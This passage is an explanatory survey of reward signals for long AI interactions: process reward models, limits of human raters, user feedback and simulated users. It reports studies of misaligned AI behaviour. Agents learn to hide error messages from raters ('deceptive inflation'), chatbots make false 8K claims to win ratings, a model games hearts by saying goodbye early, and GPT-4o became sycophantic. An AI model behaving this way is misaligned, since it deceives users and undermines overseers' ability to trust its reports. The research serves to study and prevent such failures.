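A copy of the environment repeats each edit and runs the tests while the agent carries on working, which adds only about 2 seconds to the average attempt. The following invented attempt shows how the scoring works:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Reward |
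|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists both relevant files | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 2. Opens both files | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| 3. Reads both files again | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Fixes two of four failing tests | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| 5. Breaks 10% of the tests that used to pass | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 6. Repairs the damage and fixes the other two tests | 0.25 | +0.13 |

Breaking tests and then repairing them brings no overall gain, and neither does reading a file twice. But the method also gives each step a fifth of the discounted rewards that follow it, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reading receives 0.032, not much less than the 0.043 for the original search.

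The theorem doesn't fully apply here. The potential isn't reset to zero at the end, so a failed attempt that fixed half the tests keeps some credit. The algorithm also adds each step's credit directly to that step's advantage instead of maximising the sum of the rewards.

In practice, training still led to shorter attempts than training with outcome rewards alone. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. SWE-bench Pro is a harder test. The SWE-TRACE result comes from a reconstruction by Cui and colleagues.

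| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Average turns on Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 93.5 | 34.7% |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% |

Without the test part of the potential, SWE-MILE's score on Verified fell to 60.7%, and without the file part it fell to 62.0%. Weighting either part too heavily also reduced performance. The method needs tests, a reference repair and an environment that can repeat edits exactly, so it can't score a step in an open conversation.

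### Objections and replies

In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a policy learns to exploit a learned scorer, which then needs resource-intensive retraining. DeepSeek accepted that such models could help rank finished answers, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

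Steps are easier to define for agents, because each tool call or message is a natural step. Promise scores don't require judging whether a step is correct, but they still need labels from outcomes or continuations.

A policy can still game a process reward model, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates these models as harder to game than outcome reward models. In one experiment by Choudhury, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while its scores from a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts kept rising. Using several process reward models trained on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose too.

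Better training signals may make the step model harder to exploit. In mathematics, Gadetsky and colleagues found that policies quickly learned to exploit a step model trained on correct labels. They also trained a step model without labels, using a language model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong. Policies still exploited this second model, but less often and less severely.

OPRL retrains the step model in every round on the current policy's attempts, which keeps the model closer to the behaviour it has to score. SWE-TRACE keeps a gap between the rewards for failure and success, limiting how much the policy can gain from an inflated score. These measures reduce the incentive or opportunity for gaming, but a step model can still overrate a useless action that it has not seen before.

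The same mistake can affect evaluation. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used in training and testing may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both count extra searches as progress, an agent that pads its work with them will appear to improve. Choudhury detected the fall in success only by checking whether the agent had completed its tasks.

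## Why people find long interactions hard to judge

A month of health advice or a research report has no automatic check of success like the one in Choudhury's experiment, so someone has to judge it. Reliable human judgements of long interactions are scarce for four reasons: reading takes time, raters disagree about what matters, they can't see some of the evidence, and the consequences may not appear for months. Paying raters for more hours helps with the reading time but does little about the other three problems.

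### Reading time

The software repair attempts in Zhang's SWE-bench example average about 131,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one attempt would take about seven hours to read, and a GRPO group of eight attempts would take more than a working week. Raters can skim program output, but they may miss an important line.

Measured review times come from material much shorter than long interactions. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), annotators took 5 to 10 minutes to review each conversation and rate its ten candidate replies on seven attributes. Reviewing 1,000 conversations took roughly 80 to 170 hours.

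Judging ten replies to the same history takes only 30 to 60 seconds per reply, because a person reads the history once. Suppose the history takes four minutes to read and each reply takes half a minute. Ten replies then take nine minutes, whereas ten different conversations of the same length take 45. This is one reason preference datasets contain so many pairs that differ only in the last turn.

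A policy can also learn to exploit the mistakes people make when they rate in a hurry. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers and programs written by language models. Preference training made the models better at convincing these people, but not at being correct.

### Disagreement about what matters

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. These were single replies, so the raters didn't have to follow a long conversation. After a joint 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

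Raters in a study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly when scoring a chatbot's replies. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, was 0.27 overall, and values below 0.40 count as poor. It was lowest (0.09) for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits and highest (0.30) for active listening. The raters' scores differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about ADHD.

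Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different standards. One gave a high score for stating limits only if the chatbot said that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the replies that the second psychiatrist scored 4, the first scored 96% a 2.

Averaging over more raters would make the scores more reliable. By the standard formula for combining raters, the overall average would need about 11 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8, and the factor about limits would need about 42. The averaged score would still be a compromise that may match nobody's clinical judgement. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before rating and that developers keep the approaches separate in the data.

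Some of this disagreement matters less for a reward model. A rater who is always one point stricter than the others lowers the intraclass correlation, but this constant gap doesn't affect a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each rater's own comparisons. However, a rater who gives 92% of replies the same score provides hardly any preferences to learn from.

Narrower criteria may help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between people who rated replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the raters were not specialists. They may have applied the criteria as written, while psychiatrists interpret such criteria through their own clinical experience. If so, the raters' agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but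 not that they are the right ones.

Whole conversations would give experts more context and also more to disagree about. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but did not test them.

### Evidence the rater cannot see

A rater often sees an agent's final message and perhaps a log, but not the files or web pages the agent worked with. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference training learns from such raters. In their model, a rater looks at the visible record, forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. The reward model then learns this quantity:

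apparent return = sum over possible histories of [rater's belief in that history × its true return]

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

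Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. A rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
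| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Averaging over successful and failed installations gives the return of each strategy:

| Strategy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and partly suspects one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Showing errors earns a higher reward only if the rater puts the probability of a hidden error above 5/6, or about 83%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the ranking.

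Too much suspicion causes a different fault, which they call overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure. The best strategy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4. Training instead favours trying to install CUDA with errors shown, which has a return of −2.5, because the rater can then see from the log that the agent isn't hiding anything.

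Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same visible record. Under that assumption, they prove that a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximises true return but not apparent return.

A training algorithm can correct for a rater's limited view if it is given the rater's beliefs. In four small tests with simulated raters, this correction led to the best policy three times. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command. How much the rater values each case therefore can't be inferred from the comparisons. With real people, a developer would also have to estimate the raters' beliefs.

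### Consequences that have not happened yet

Even a complete record leaves out what happens afterwards. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed out that telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive but delay treatment for years.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings reward false optimism. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A user who rates the advice immediately has to predict that result, and the prediction depends partly on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by raising the user's expectations, even if the result gets worse.

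Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and leaves a little disappointed. If it claims that one of them is 8K, the shopper buys that one and leaves happy. The shopper would therefore rate the false claim higher than the honest answer right after the conversation, but lower once the television arrived.

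Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people come to harm for the sake of a rating would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome:

1. A simulated user asks the chatbot about three options and chooses one of them or none.
2. A language model acting as a world model generates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement.
3. An evaluator sees the conversation together with this outcome.
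4. The evaluator compares two such interactions, and the preferred one becomes training data for PPO or DPO.

They tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. The chatbot could see a full table of features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as the user, the evaluator and the world model. True utility was −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the user's requirement and 0 if the user chose nothing. If the option met the requirement, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

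When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. Both rose when chatbots were trained with simulated outcomes. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the one trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. Participants asked about product features and prices, received replies prepared in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately afterwards. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

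| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one left most users with regrets. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The participants were not spending their own money on something they needed, so ratings might drop more after a real disappointment.

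### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A world model will sometimes predict the wrong outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less damage than a misled rater's, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. If the world model wrongly treats a 4K television as 8K one time in ten, a false promise of 8K gets an undeserved good rating one time in ten. The honest answer still gets better ratings on average, and the chatbot can't make the error more common by making stronger promises.

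For this protection to work, the world model's predictions must not depend on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt includes the conversation and the world model treats a false claim as true, the simulated outcome will repeat the claim and training will reward it again.

The argument also doesn't cover errors about the options themselves. In an invented example, laptop A suits 80% of users and laptop B suits 60%, but the simulator estimates 70% and 90%. A chatbot trained on the simulated outcomes learns to recommend laptop B to everyone. It may describe both laptops truthfully, but its recommendation suits only 60% of users, when laptop A would have suited 80%.

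In these experiments, a table of features determined whether a purchase was right. The effects of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate, because they depend on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues accept that one simple simulated outcome may not be enough for such cases.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge for several of these reasons, although each proposal takes only minutes to read. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

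In *TASTE*, each researcher had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. The ratings took about 90 hours of expert time in total. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that 10 minutes was too little for a considered opinion.

Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues limited the analysis to revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which left only 65 of 353 comparisons.

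Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
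| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing and more careful reading could address the first two causes, which accounted for 23% of the disagreements. Another 23% were about empirical questions that the researchers could not settle by rereading, often because the research hadn't been done. A further 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable.

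The final test contains 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. These are clear cases, so typical agreement is lower.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Models often favoured the proposal that answered the prompt most directly, even though they were told not to focus on this. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little, but none of these results suggests a model could replace the researchers as a source of labels.

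### Splitting, critiques and selected segments

One way to reduce reading time is to split a task into parts that people can check. In 2021, OpenAI researchers led by Jeff Wu trained a model to summarise books this way. It summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until one remained. A rater could check each step against a short text without reading the whole book. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people.

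Splitting a long interaction into parts and judging each one works less well when quality depends on how the parts fit together. An edit at turn 12 may look correct until another edit at turn 40 conflicts with it. Rating errors also accumulate. If raters judge each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they judge all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time.

Splitting the judgement into separate questions has limits too. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of a harm correlated at 0.91. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk, so the two questions gave little more information than one.

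A second aid is a critique in which a model points out possible mistakes for the rater to check. The critique could correct a misreading or mention earlier work the rater doesn't know. It can't settle a disagreement about values, and a model with the same limited view as the rater will miss the same hidden failures.

How the critique is presented also affects how much people trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers led by Rishub Jain found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. People's trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. The experiment used factual claims, which are easier to check than a choice between research proposals.

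Raters can also read only selected segments of an interaction. Shorter segments may give cleaner labels, since Chen, Hong and colleagues found turn-level preferences easier to model than preferences between whole conversations. But raters may miss important evidence in the parts they don't read. If one turn out of 64 is harmful and a rater reads 16 turns chosen at random, they have a 25% chance of seeing it. A model could select suspicious turns instead, but the rater would then miss any harmful turns it didn't select.

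Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap partial views with occasional expensive full ones. The CUDA example gives a rough idea of how many full views this might take. Suppose the rater inspects the computer itself after a random share q of attempts, and the learned score averages the rater's conclusions with and without inspection. A hidden failure then scores:

−2(1 − q) − 5q = −2 − 3q

The expected score for hiding an error falls below the −4 for an openly reported failure only if the rater inspects more than two-thirds of attempts. If the penalty for hiding an error rises from 1 to 3, inspecting just over a quarter is enough. A developer who penalises concealment much more heavily than failure can therefore inspect far fewer attempts, as long as the agent can't predict which ones the rater will inspect.

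## Learning from real and simulated users

Paid raters judge conversations that other people had, whereas users know what they wanted, have already read the replies and may later find out whether the advice worked. Users' reactions cost the developer almost nothing. But most users give no feedback, and those who do aren't trying to grade accurately. Simulated users react to every reply, though not necessarily as people would.

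### What users reveal

| Signal | What it measures | Whose view is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs button | A deliberate reaction to one message | Nearly everyone, since few users press buttons |
| Praise in a message | Approval, or politeness | Satisfied users who simply leave |
| Rephrased request or correction | The user saw a problem and still wants an answer | Users who gave up or didn't notice the error |
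| Continued use | Whether the service was worth returning to | People who had only one task, however well it went |

Users very rarely press feedback buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Hearts are most common in conversations for companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

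Users' follow-up messages are a richer source of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% repeated a request with new information or feedback, 4.8% repeated it without any, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were repeated requests with feedback, partly because the average conversation lasts 2.5 turns and users who are satisfied or have given up tend to have left by then.

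These messages are hard to classify automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations and compared the labels with GPT-4o-mini's. Only 61% of the turns GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the real cases. Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one of their two collections, many of the praised replies went to users who were trying to get the chatbot to ignore its safety rules and thanked it when it did.

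Continued use is closer to what a company wants, but it doesn't show which reply brought the user back. Han and colleagues therefore used it to choose between feedback buttons. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both press more hearts and return more often.

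### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. The model took up to ten turns of history as input and learned from a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often replies actually received hearts.

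They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

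A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The goodbyes are a form of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The policy learned to say goodbye even when the user had just said hello. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Clarifying questions can lead to better answers later, but users seldom give them hearts.

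The experiment counted hearts per message, so ending conversations early could raise the rate without pleasing more people. For example, one heart in a ten-message conversation is a rate of 10%, but if the chatbot ends the same conversation after five messages and still gets the heart, the rate is 20%.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with this. The model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions.

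### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with button feedback. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI described the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. According to the second post, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

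The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can change which reply wins. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the user signal has a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply's lead is:

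0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

The honest reply wins at a weight of 25% but loses at 30%. A developer who tests only at 25% would miss this change.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the replies.

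OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics looked good, and add a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In August, its report on GPT-5 described scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training.

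### Using the content of a correction

A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong, whereas "add figures for each year" also explains how to fix it. Jin and colleagues used such messages in a method called RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction). The first version works as follows:

1. Find a user message that asks for a change to the previous reply.
2. Have the model rewrite that reply using the user's comment.
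3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and remove other low-quality pairs.
4. Train the policy with DPO to prefer the rewrite, given the earlier conversation and a summary of the user's past preferences.

The second version covers requests without follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each request, a reward model scores them based on the user's preferences, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair.

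Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The original Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 46.3% when the rewrites ignored the user's comment and to 52.0% when they used it. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the model trained on rewrites that used the comment to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time.

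The comments improved results much less on general tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to standard prompts, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.2% with comments and 34.7% without. Most of the improvement on users' own requests depended on filtering. In an ablation, training on unfiltered rewrites improved the result by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after filtering. RLHI therefore still needs a conventional reward model to select which user comments to learn from.

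Liu and colleagues found more mixed results two months earlier. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new replies to requests from the logs, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those replies. The table shows their results with WildChat. MT-Bench contains 80 short two-turn questions, while WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
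|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, marked good or bad by users' reactions | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with replies that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on short questions, but on complex requests it gave much lower scores than ignoring the complaint. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on complex requests with LMSYS, their other collection of conversations. They suggest that complex requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

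The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Corrections show what a particular user wanted, and RLHI's largest gains came on tests of how well a model met individual users' preferences. Neither study shows that training on corrections reliably improves a model's general ability. The studies also differed in filtering and training method, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

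### Turning the next message into credit

A user's next message can also help with credit assignment, because it follows directly from what the agent just did. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use it this way in FACA (feedback-aware credit assignment). The method treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment, and scores that segment by the user's reaction:

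- **+1** if the user confirms, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information that the agent asked for.
- **0** if the reaction is vague or unreadable.
- **−1** if the user asks for clarification, objects to a proposal or changes their mind.

FACA groups these scores from different attempts by task and by position in the sequence of user messages. It standardises them within each group, as GRPO does with outcome rewards, and adds half the result to the outcome advantage. If six of eight attempts get +1 at the second user message and two get −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The advantage then rises by 0.29 for the six segments scored +1 and falls by 0.87 for the other two.

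Zhao and colleagues tested FACA on nine sets of customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. The table groups the agents' success rates for two sizes of Qwen3, averaged over three training runs.

| Tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two telecom sets | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
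| Seven other sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
| All nine | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |

Almost all of the larger model's improvement came from telecom. On one set of retail tasks, FACA lowered the smaller model's success rate from 52.2% to 43.8%, and on another it lowered the larger model's from 69.0% to 62.3%. In a separate test of collaboration, FACA also slightly reduced how often agents delivered a finished travel plan.

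Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are most informative when users can see the effect of the agent's last step. In the telecom tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happens. In retail, the important changes happen in a database that the customer can't see.

This explanation is incomplete, because reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks. FACA never scored a reaction in a telecom task during training, so the policy must have learned something elsewhere that helped with telecom tasks. It may have learned to hand control back to the user. On one telecom set, the larger FACA model solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only model failed. In 68 of them, the outcome-only model had reached its error limit. In the example Zhao and colleagues describe, it kept trying to use tools that only the customer could operate.

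The content and timing of the reactions mattered. In a single run of each version, the smaller model averaged 39.4% with correctly matched reactions, 33.9% when each reaction was assigned to the wrong segment, and 32.7% when the signs were random. It averaged 34.7% with outcome rewards alone.

FACA has not yet learned from real users. Its simulator attached a private label, such as "challenge" or "confirm", to each message, and the algorithm used that label instead of interpreting the words. Real users don't label their messages, so the labels would have to be inferred, and GPT-4o-mini's errors in the study by Liu and colleagues suggest how noisy they might be.

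### When users thank the model for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) shows what can happen when a small model learns from reactions without checking outcomes. A model with 0.6 billion parameters worked through 30 shopping tasks a day on WebShop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 separate runs of up to a year, all with simulated users.

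When the true outcome was used to judge the model's work, its score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved for several days and then declined. In year-long runs where it also saw the user's words, its average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to read users' reactions. One version scored politeness as success. It gave the top score to a conversation in which the shopping model bought nothing and the simulated user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night, and the shopping model mostly stopped buying anything.

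A later version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. This reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of runs that used true outcomes. But the reader accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 these four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp did not establish why. A run limited to two lessons a day but judged by the true outcome would help show whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

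Interpreting users' replies more accurately can't help when the users don't know what happened. In customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, one of the tests used for FACA, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the right record. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, so 80% of the attempts that the reader accepted were failures. The success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reader's judgments fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so false thanks don't explain the whole decline. FACA avoids some of this risk by keeping the verified outcome as the main part of its signal.

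User satisfaction may be easier to infer from both the course of a conversation and its words than from the words alone. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) trained a model called TRACE on features such as response times, repeated replies and drift away from the user's goal. The features included similarities between messages, but not the text itself. When two conversations by the same person had different satisfaction ratings, TRACE identified the better-rated one 68.2% of the time. A language model given the full transcript was right 70.0% of the time, and combining the two approaches raised accuracy to 80.2%.

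Those ratings came from recruited participants, and the experiment did not use the scores to train a policy. A pattern that predicts satisfaction may stop doing so once a policy learns to produce it, as happened with goodbyes and hearts.

### What a log cannot show

A log records one reply at each point and the user's reaction to that reply. If the assistant wrote a generic cover letter and the user complained, the log doesn't show how the user would have responded if the assistant had asked about the job instead. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests with fixed conversations, where the model can't affect what the user says next.

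The problem grows with each turn. If a new policy would give a reply equivalent to the logged one 30% of the time, it would match five logged replies in a row in only about one in 400 conversations. In the rest, at least one of the user's recorded messages would follow something the new policy wouldn't have said.

For RLHI, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but had Llama write new assistant replies, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. A user's complaint in the resulting data was therefore about a different reply and may not fit the new one.

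A user simulator can respond to whatever the policy writes, including several alternative replies from the same point in a conversation, as in CollabLLM. It can also report things that real users rarely state, such as how their mood has changed.

### Rewards from a simulated user's feelings

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, train models to give emotional support. One language model plays a distressed user, and another judges how each reply affects three needs: to be understood, to be comforted and to receive practical help. Three numbers track how far each need is from being met. The reward is the reduction in the overall distance:

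reward at turn t = √(x²_(t−1) + y²_(t−1) + z²_(t−1)) − √(x²_t + y²_t + z²_t)

If the numbers go from (6, 8, 0) to (6, 2.5, 0), the distance falls from 10 to 6.5 and the reply earns 3.5. Like other rewards based on a change in potential, this reward gives a reply no credit for earlier progress.

MICA credits each turn with its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. It compares the longer-term total with those from other attempts at the same turn number, because conversations diverge too quickly for exact matches. The table shows scores on EMPA, the benchmark from which Zhang and colleagues built their training environment. GRPO used the same rewards but summed them over each conversation.

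| Model | Before training | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

The improvements were much smaller on tests that MICA did not train for. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.2 to 74.5.

EIBench tracks the user's negative emotion and the quality of the relationship, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Its 2,222 scenarios cover comforting someone, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake and building rapport. Each scenario defines a realistic success and a clear failure. For example, if anger starts at 75 and the success level is 30, a final value of 48 gives a score of (75 − 48) / (75 − 30) = 0.6. The final reward averages this score with a similar one for the relationship.

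Zhu and colleagues also use the changes after each reply to redistribute credit within a conversation. They subtract the conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward, so rewards of 0.10, 0.02 and −0.06 become 0.08, 0 and −0.08. The adjusted rewards sum to zero, so the conversation's overall reward still depends only on its outcome.

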